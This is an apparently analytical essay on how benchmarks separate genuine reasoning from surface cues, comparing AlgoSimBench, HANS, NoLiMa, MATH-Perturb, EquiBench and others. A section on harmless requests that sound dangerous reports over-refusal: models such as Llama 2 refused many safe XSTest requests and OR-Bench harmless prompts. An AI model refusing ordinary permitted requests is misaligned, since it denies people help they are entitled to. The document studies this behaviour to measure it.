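Even a system that solved every contest problem might not score 100% on AlgoSimBench, because the answer key depends on the labels. The Bytecity problem has two, binary search and ternary search. The ternary search looks for the best meeting point instead of the shortest time. If everyone meets at point $x$, the time needed is

$$T(x) = \max_i \frac{|x - x_i|}{v_i}.$$

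$T(x)$ falls and then rises as $x$ moves along the road. The search compares two points inside the current range, discards the stretch beyond the worse one, and repeats. Both methods solve the problem well, and the labels here include both.

Most problems have only one label, but some surely have a second good method that nobody recorded, and a distractor that uses it could be a sensible match. The rule against distractors from the same subcategory should prevent this when the two methods are closely related, such as binary and ternary search, but not when they are a greedy algorithm and dynamic programming.

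The best score with expert programs is 72.6%, by o3-mini, which got 110 questions wrong. o3-mini scored 75.1% with its own draft programs, so 72.6% isn't a true ceiling. Label problems probably don't explain most of the errors either. If each ambiguous question has one distractor as good as the target, a perfect system should still get half of those questions right. About 55% of all the questions would have to be ambiguous to limit a perfect system to 72.6%, which seems too many. If 10% were ambiguous, the ceiling would be 95%. Experts could settle much of this by checking the 110 questions by hand.

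Human scores would help too, but neither version of the paper reports any. The first version says that even experienced programmers often find it hard to recognise similar problems, but it doesn't test them. If experienced contestants agreed with the answer key on only 85% of the questions, a model's score of 95% would need explaining. The model might be better than the contestants, but it might also have memorised the labels or learned to pick the story that is the odd one out.

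Designers could also check the labels against how programs behave. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) presents BehaveSim, which compares algorithms by how they behave as they solve a problem, and reports that it can distinguish algorithms that behave differently where existing measures can't. Designers could run a measure like this on many accepted solutions to the same contest problem and add labels where the solutions fall into distinct groups. Matching two different problems this way would be harder because their programs take different inputs. BehaveSim also doesn't account for running time or memory use, which often matter in choosing a contest algorithm.

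### Designing a test that neither strategy can beat

The simplest remedy is to vary the target's place in the similarity ranking. If the target is the most similar option in a quarter of the questions, the second most similar in another quarter, and so on, a model that always picks the option at the same rank will score no better than chance.

| Strategy | Target always least similar | Target equally often in each place |
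|---|---:|---:|
| Pick the most similar option | 0% | 25% |
| Pick the least similar option | 100% | 25% |
| Guess | 25% | 25% |
| Find the method every time | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the strategies use the same scorer as the designers and that the answer key is right.

Li and Mooney could do this without finding any new targets, because they have so many possible distractors. For a target with a similarity of 0.71, designers could choose some distractors above 0.71 and some below. They should also match the size of the gaps, as Hsieh and colleagues did with their grid, so that the target isn't always far from the other options.

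Reporting accuracy separately for each quarter would show which strategy a system used. A system that follows wording would do best when the target is the most similar option, and one that looks for the odd story would do best when the target is the least similar. A system that finds the method should do about equally well in all four quarters. With 402 questions, the accuracy for each quarter would have a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the test could detect a strong preference but not a slight one.

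Balancing similarity under a single embedding model can still leave other cues for models to exploit, as happened with SugarCrepe. Designers could select items using several quite different scorers, such as BM25, an embedding model and text length, and hold out another to check the result. Udandarao and colleagues recommend against relying on filtering at all. They prefer to draw right and wrong options from the same source, use several of each and require systems to match whole groups of them.

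Two baselines would catch many of the remaining flaws. One picks the option least similar to the reference problem, which requires only the similarity scores. The other has a system choose among the options without seeing the reference problem. *BenchMarker*, a checking tool by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), automates a version of the second baseline with a majority vote of three language models. It flags a question when the models find the right answer from the options but can't reconstruct what the question asked.

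An untrained model can miss a cue that another model would learn from examples. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends training a model on part of the test, with the essential input removed, and measuring how well it does on the rest. For AlgoSimBench, designers would have to exclude any training question that shares a problem with a held-out question. Otherwise, the model could remember which problems tend to be targets.

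A repaired benchmark needs the same checks as the original. Balepur and colleagues used *BenchMarker* to examine MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test with extra distractors written by language models. The distractors lowered scores as intended, but some were implausible, and some questions now had more than one right answer. The researchers also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, and models tended to score higher on questions that had appeared there.

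AlgoSimBench's answers are public too. Developers can avoid training on its 402 questions, but a model trained on other questions made by the same rule could still learn to pick the least similar option. A separate test set of new problems, with right answers at every similarity rank, would show whether the model had also learned to recognise the methods.

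## Tests that balance, remove or rewrite the surface cue

Picking the least similar option could work on AlgoSimBench because its wording cue is always reversed. Some other benchmarks balance the cue, so that it points to the right answer about half the time. Others remove it, or keep much of a familiar problem's wording but change the details so that the familiar solution fails. A good way to compare these benchmarks is to work out what a program that used only wording would score on each.

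### Balanced cues

Suppose each item on a test has two possible answers, and a surface cue points to the right one on half of the items and the wrong one on the other half. A system that always follows the cue scores 50%, and so does a system that always picks the other answer.

The drawback is that the overall score can't distinguish following the cue from guessing. Suppose a system finds the answer on a share $r$ of the items and follows the cue on the rest. It scores 1 on the aligned half and $r$ on the misleading half, for an average of $(1+r)/2$. A system that guesses on the rest scores

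$$r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2},$$

which is the same. With $r = 0.2$, both score 60% overall. But the first scores 100% and 20% on the two halves, while the second scores 60% on each, so researchers need to report the halves separately.

Winograd schemas balance cues by changing a single word. In an example from *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012), a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer both times, so it gets one question right and one wrong, and would score zero on the pair if credit required both answers to be right.

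The balance fails if the changed word is associated with one of the answers. Levesque and colleagues warn against schemas such as one where a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast, since "fast" is associated with racecars in any text. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair and colleagues (2018) judged that 37 of the 273 schemas in the standard collection had such an association.

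The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% of a set of similar questions right. In 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues built *WinoGrande*, a collection of about 44,000 such problems, and used models to filter out the easier ones. The best model scored 79.1% on it, while people scored 94.0%. After training on WinoGrande, the same model scored 90.1% on the original 273 schemas. The original test was therefore largely solved by 2019, though it's hard to say how much of this success came from common sense and how much from associations the designers had missed.

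### When high overlap is constant

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether a system can recognize when two sentences that share most of their words have the same meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have identical words but different meanings. The researchers made the pairs by swapping words and translating sentences into another language and back, and people then labelled them.

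Since every pair in PAWS has high word overlap, a system that treats overlap as a sign of paraphrase always answers "yes", and its score equals the share of pairs that are paraphrases. That share is about 44% in the part of PAWS built from Wikipedia and about 28% in the test set built from Quora questions. BERT trained on ordinary pairs of Quora questions scored about 34% on the PAWS Quora test set, close to the score for always answering "yes". When PAWS examples were added to its training, it scored 83%.

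The mix of correct answers in PAWS explains most of the 34% score, although a score that low on a yes-or-no test looks like the result of a reversed cue. Always answering "no" would score about 72% on the same set, so 50% is a poor baseline for judging PAWS scores.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 items written from templates. In each item, a system reads one sentence and says whether a second follows from it. Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second follows in only half of the items. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor."

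McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs from the work on filtering. MNLI's training data has 2,419 examples in which the second sentence consists entirely of words from the first, and in 2,158 of these (89%) the second sentence follows from the first. Word overlap is therefore a good shortcut in MNLI. On HANS, the models were almost always right when the second sentence followed from the first, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it didn't.

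Random guessing scores much higher than that on the misleading half. MNLI has three labels, and two of them ("neutral" and "contradiction") count as "does not follow" on HANS. Choosing among the three at random would therefore score 67% on the misleading half and 33% on the aligned half, or 50% overall.

HANS alone can't distinguish a system that follows overlap from one that always answers "yes", because every item has complete overlap. BERT doesn't always answer "yes", since it got about 84% right on MNLI, where "yes" is the correct answer only a third of the time.

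Models with similar scores on an ordinary test can also differ greatly on a controlled one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but between 0% and 66% on the HANS items that swap only a sentence's subject and object. Results from a single trained copy are therefore weak evidence about what that type of model will do.

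### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

The same design can test whether a language model refuses requests because of individual words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 contrasting requests that are unsafe. A model that refused every request containing a word like "kill" would refuse nearly all 450, so it would be right on the 200 unsafe requests (44% of the total) and wrong on almost all the safe ones. A model that answered everything would score 56%.

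Llama 2, with its standard instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 22%. A model that relied only on trigger words would have refused nearly all of them. We also can't tell from the refusals which feature caused them, because a cautious model might refuse anything near a sensitive subject, whatever the exact words.

Developers can reduce these refusals by making a model less cautious in general, without teaching it to tell the two kinds of request apart. *OR-Bench* (2024) tested models on 80,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. XSTest needs its unsafe half because without it, a model that never refused would get the best score.

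*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) tests classifiers meant to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The test contains no attacks, only 339 harmless prompts with words that are common in attacks. Leading classifiers got only about 60% of them right, which shows that harmless prompts with these words often set off false alarms. Li and Liu call this score close to random guessing, but it doesn't measure whether a classifier can distinguish harmless uses of the words from harmful ones. Because every prompt is harmless, a classifier that followed the trigger words would score 0% and one that approved everything would score 100%. Measuring that ability would also require attacks that use the same words.

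### Removing shared words from long texts

Tests of long-text reading often hide a sentence, called a needle, in a long document and ask about it. If the question repeats the needle's words, a simple word search can find the needle. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) uses questions that share almost no words with their needles. In one example, the needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Answering it requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

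Only about 7% of the words in a NoLiMa question appear in the relevant text, compared with about 90% in the original needle test. With so little to match, a program that matches words would have to guess a name, so it should score close to zero. It would not score below chance, because word overlap doesn't favor any particular answer.

The table shows scores for several models at different text lengths, measured in tokens. The figures for the two Qwen models come from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026).

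| Model | Short text | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 95.7% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 81.5% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 36.7% | 32.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.6% | 19.4% | 4.0% |

The larger models' scores on short texts show that they can recall the facts and make the inference. They fail when the needle is in a long text. Of the 12 models in the original study, ten fell below half of their short-text scores at 32,000 tokens. Reasoning helped, but OpenAI's o1 still fell from almost 100% to 31% on the ten hardest combinations of needle and question.

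Length alone could make any task harder, so Modarressi and colleagues also put the shared words back. Models then did much better at the same lengths, which suggests that the missing overlap accounts for much of the drop. In another variant, they added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, such as a mention of Dresden that has nothing to do with any character. Word overlap then pointed to the wrong sentence, and scores fell further.

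*UNREAL* (2026) found a similar effect with distractors from a retriever. When the right passage was always present, passages retrieved for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did, and the gap grew with the number of passages. Retrieved passages tend to resemble the question, so a system that retrieves passages before answering may surround the evidence with effective distractors.

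Models have improved since 2025, though most of the newer results available are for small ones. The query-guided method, which adjusts how a model represents positions in the text according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Without this method, the same model scored 77.0% at 32,000 tokens on a more ordinary question-answering task. The current leading models would probably score well above GPT-4.1 on NoLiMa, but it is less clear how far their scores would fall at a million tokens.

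A wrong answer on NoLiMa can mean that a model didn't find the needle, or that it found the needle but didn't connect the opera house with Dresden. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses this by requiring models to cite the needle as well as answer, in texts of up to a million characters. Removing shared words also leaves some surface similarity. "Semper Opera House" and "Dresden" often appear in the same documents, so an embedding may place them close together without representing where the building is.

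### Small edits that break the old solution

A model that has seen many solved problems may recognise one by its wording and apply the solution it remembers. Designers can test for this by making a small edit that leaves the problem looking familiar but changes the method needed to solve it. MathNet's theatre story does the opposite, changing the wording but keeping the mathematics.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Perturb* from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a popular set of competition problems. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method, usually by changing some numbers. A hard edit makes the original method fail. The students kept both kinds of edit as small as possible.

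In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people give presentations in a particular order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the other two must be that person's neighbours in either order. That gives 20 of the 720 possible ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36.

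Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this edited problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 failures, it correctly reasoned that the three people must be sitting consecutively, but then gave the old answer of 1/12, ignoring the requirement that the person in the middle present second.

The table gives results for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
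| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Simple edits made little difference to most models, so they had not just memorised the answers. The hard edits lowered every model's score considerably, but the students were told to write problems that need deeper mathematics, which would lower the score even of a model that had never seen the originals.

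To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to a remembered method or assumption. If the 40% held for all 60 of o1-mini's errors, it would account for 24 problems, or about nine percentage points of its score. With a sample of 20, though, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

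Some of these cases are also debatable. One edited problem asks for the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, where the original asked for all of them. o1-mini listed both 10 and 13 instead of just 10 in a quarter of its attempts. Huang and colleagues count this as remembering what the original asked for, but it might only be careless reading of the last few words.

### Why these tests have no floor to fall below

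MATH-Perturb requires a model to write the answer itself, so chance is too close to zero for a score to fall below it, as in a search over a large collection. Every edited problem has a different answer from the original, so a program that recited the old answers would score 0%, about the same as one that guessed at random.

Wrong answers can therefore show that a model was misled, even though a low score alone can't. Someone guessing on a multiple-choice test will often pick the option that a misleading cue favours, but someone who doesn't know the answer to a free-response question will rarely write the original problem's answer, such as 1/12, by accident. If a model gives that answer far more often than coincidence would explain, it is probably solving the original problem instead of the rewritten one.

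Huang and colleagues found that these matches made up less than 10% of the errors for every model except o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. These three make fewer ordinary mistakes, so it makes sense that remembered answers are a larger share of their errors. The count is a lower limit on the errors caused by reusing an old method, because applying that method to new numbers usually produces a new wrong answer, which isn't a match.

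### Rewriting programming problems

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *AlgoBench*, applied the idea to competitive programming and partly automated it. They began with 300 problems whose algorithms they had labelled by hand. Ten rules generated changes, such as raising the input size, adding updates to fixed data or changing what the program must minimise. A language model then drafted the new statements.

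In one of the original problems, the solver gets a list of numbers and must find the sums of many stretches of it. The standard solution stores running totals, so the sum of positions 5 to 9 is the total up to position 9 minus the total up to position 4. In the new version, some operations add a number to every item in a stretch, and others require finding the largest item in a stretch instead of the sum. Running totals can't handle these operations, so the new problem needs a segment tree with delayed updates.

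Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed four checks:

1. The original solution must give a wrong answer, run too slowly or use too much memory.
2. A new solution must agree with a slow but reliable program on at least 1,000 small inputs.
3. The new statement must not be too similar to the original.
4. The new solution must have the running time and memory use that the designers intended.

The third check makes AlgoBench a weaker test of wording than MATH-Perturb. On average, the old and new statements share about 46% of the distinct words that appear in either, so a model that fails is less likely to have mistaken the new problem for the old one. Song and colleagues also found that models did worse when the new algorithm was further from the old one. The link between performance and shared wording was weaker and could be due to chance.

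GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the original problems and 55.8% of the new ones on its first attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 86.5% to 56.5%, and five older models averaged 85.1% and 53.6%. These figures are less reliable than the benchmark's size suggests, because Song and colleagues tested the two newer models on only 52 problems and fully verified the older models' results on only 11. On those 11, the older models dropped by an average of 16.0 points, about half as much, and GPT-4o didn't drop at all.

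A model that always wrote the original solution would solve about 3% of the new problems, because the first check missed a few that this solution still solves. A program can also pass the tests with an incorrect algorithm. On one of the 11 problems, every sampled program passed using a greedy rule that gives wrong answers on some inputs.

Song and colleagues classified 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs by hand. They found that 42.3% used the original algorithm, 21.8% took a sensible approach that was too slow, and only 9.0% failed because of ordinary bugs. The reuse of the original algorithm is better evidence of a misleading cue than the drop in the score, because harder problems alone wouldn't make a model choose that algorithm.

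### Retrieving the problem that misleads

Small edits are especially risky for systems that look up a similar solved problem before answering. Huang and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to search all 279 original problems for the source of each edited one. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.995 for simple edits and 0.986 for hard ones, so the original nearly always ranked first. An embedding search would therefore retrieve the original solution for both kinds of edit, with almost no sign that it works for the simple ones but fails for the hard ones.

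Showing models the original problem and its solution improved nearly every model's score on the simple edits. On the hard edits, the net gain was less than five percentage points for most models. The large commercial models solved 24% to 40% of the problems they had previously failed, presumably because the solution contained useful mathematics, but they also failed many they had previously solved.

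Song and colleagues got mixed results when they gave models the most similar source problem. Retrieval helped the newer models solve more of the new problems, with GPT-5.4 rising from 55.8% to 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 56.5% to 72.1%. But the reported rate at which models reused the old algorithm also rose, from 19.2% to 27.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 12.8% to 17.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increase, from 3.6% to 30.0%. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval can anchor a model to the old algorithm.

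That conclusion depends partly on what the rate measures. The paper defines it as the share of incorrect programs that reuse the old algorithm. By that definition, GPT-5.4 reused the old algorithm in 8.5% of all its programs without retrieval (19.2% of the 44.2% that failed) and 8.1% with retrieval, so the rate rose only because retrieval fixed more of the other errors. However, the published rate for GPT-4o is 19.7%, less than half of what the hand classification found among its failures. The published rates may therefore be shares of all programs, in which case GPT-5.4 did reuse the old algorithm more often with retrieval.

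Gemini's increase holds under either reading, though it comes from only 11 problems. Three other models reused the old algorithm less often with retrieval, including Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell from 22.7% to 12.1%. I therefore see anchoring as a risk for some models rather than a general effect of retrieval. Publishing the counts of all programs, with and without the source problem, would make the comparison much clearer.

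### Pairs of programs

Program equivalence defines sameness more precisely than contest labels do, because two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, and half the pairs in each category are equivalent. Models answer yes or no, so chance is 50%.

One category uses CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics chips. For the equivalent pairs, a tool reorganised the same calculation in different ways, for example by loading data in blocks. The programs in the other pairs do different calculations. The two programs in a pair look very different whether or not they are equivalent, so a system that judged by appearance would label nearly every pair as not equivalent and score about 50%. Another category uses the low-level instructions of ordinary processors, and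 there a tool searched for a faster version of each program.

| Model | CUDA, equivalent | CUDA, different | Processor code, equivalent | Processor code, different |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-mini | 2.5% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5% | 93.0% | 44.0% | 94.5% |
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 94.0% | 57.5% | 99.0% |

On CUDA, o1-mini scored 50.7% overall, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because it called almost every pair different. It recognised 5 of the 200 equivalent pairs and wrongly called 2 of the 200 non-equivalent pairs equivalent. That difference is too small to show that it could distinguish the two kinds of pair.

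Other models reach the same overall score by almost always saying yes. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) reran two of EquiBench's categories and added a new dataset of contest programs. Mistral-7B scored 51% on both EquiBench categories. On the new dataset, it accepted every pair of correct programs and recognised only 2% to 3% of the pairs in which one program was wrong. Both programs in a pair try to solve the same problem, so a general resemblance could be enough to produce a yes, but a preference for the word "yes" would produce the same answers. OpenAI's o4-mini was much better balanced, scoring 80% to 84% on pairs of correct programs and 83% to 93% on pairs with a wrong one, though Sun and colleagues found that similarity still partly influenced its answers.

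A strong preference for one answer can also hide real ability. *SCRBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-nano recognised 11.64% of equivalent pairs and 99.33% of different ones, an average of 55.5%. Psychologists separate ability from preference in yes-or-no tasks with the measure

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of different pairs that the model calls different, $F$ is the share of equivalent pairs that it calls different, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Here $H$ is 0.9933 and $F$ is 0.8836, so $d'$ is about 1.28. A model with that $d'$ and no preference for either answer would score about 74%.

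Removing a worked example from the prompt raised the model's score to 64.7%, mostly because it accepted more equivalent pairs. Its $d'$ rose to only about 1.61, which corresponds to a score of 79% if the model favored neither answer. The low original score therefore came more from the model's bias toward answering no than from an inability to distinguish equivalent from non-equivalent programs. These conversions assume that the model's evidence is normally distributed and equally variable for both kinds of pair.

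In another EquiBench category, a tool deleted code from a program, which leaves the program equivalent only if the deleted code never runs. Six of the 17 models scored more than two standard errors below the 50% chance level, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest at 38.5%. Always giving the same answer would score exactly 50%, so some feature must have led these models to accept the harmful deletions more often than the harmless ones. The amount of code deleted is one candidate, though nobody designed this as a reversed cue.

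### Crossing text with behaviour

*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* introduced BehaveSim, the measure of how algorithms behave as they run. The study separates wording from method more completely by classifying pairs of programs by whether they are similar in text, output and behaviour, which gives eight combinations. Two are trivial, because the programs are alike or unlike in every respect, and two are impossible, because programs that behave alike can't give different results. The table shows the average similarity scores for the other four.

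| Text | Output | Behaviour | Example | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Similar | Same | Different | Matrix multiplication with its loops reordered | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Similar | Different | Different | A small change to one condition | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Different | Same | Similar | The same tree search written with a loop and with recursion | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Different | Same | Different | Quicksort and bubble sort | 0.73 | 0.46 |

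The embedding gives its highest scores to pairs of programs that have similar text but behave differently. If a designer took the target from the third row and the distractors from the first two, a retriever using this embedding would usually score below chance, as on AlgoSimBench. All the other measures based on text or program structure follow the same pattern. Even syntax-tree similarity, which compares the programs' grammatical structure, averages 1.00 for the second row and 0.76 for the third.

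The embedding's average falls from 0.87 in the third row to 0.73 in the fourth, which suggests that it captures something besides text. But the pairs in the fourth row may also be less alike in wording, since BLEU, which only counts shared sequences of words and symbols, falls from 0.42 to 0.16.

BehaveSim's perfect score in the third row is partly a result of the test's design, because the same researchers chose the pairs and defined behaviour as the sequence of intermediate solutions that BehaveSim compares. Many programmers would also call the two versions of matrix multiplication the same algorithm.

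### How the designs compare

The table's third column gives the approximate score of a program that uses only the surface cue, or that answers a rewritten problem with the solution to the original.

| Design | State of the cue | Cue-only score | What a low score shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoSimBench | Reversed | 0% with the selecting model, usually under 25% with others | Below 25%, reliance on surface features | Picking the least similar option may work |
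| Winograd schemas | Balanced within pairs | 50% | Failure to use the changed word | Some words are associated with an answer |
| PAWS | High in every pair | 28% or 44%, depending on the part | A tendency to treat shared words as shared meaning | Unequal numbers of yes and no answers |
| HANS | Balanced | 50% overall, 0% on the misleading half | On the misleading half, reliance on overlap | Templates, and large differences between training runs |
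| XSTest | Roughly balanced | 44% overall, near 0% on safe requests | On safe requests, reliance on trigger words or general caution | Small and public |
| NoLiMa | Shared words removed | Near 0% | Failure to find the needle or make the inference | Related words remain |
| MATH-Perturb | Wording kept, old solution fails | 0% | Reuse of an old method or lack of skill | Edited problems are also harder |
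| AlgoBench | Wording partly kept, old solution fails | About 3% | Reuse of an old algorithm or lack of skill | Few problems tested |
| EquiBench (CUDA) | Different appearance in both halves | 50% overall, near 0% on equivalent pairs | On equivalent pairs, reliance on appearance or a preference for "no" | The overall score hides constant answers |
| Text crossed with behaviour | Separated from method | No single score | Not applicable, since it compares similarity measures | Depends on how the designers define behaviour |
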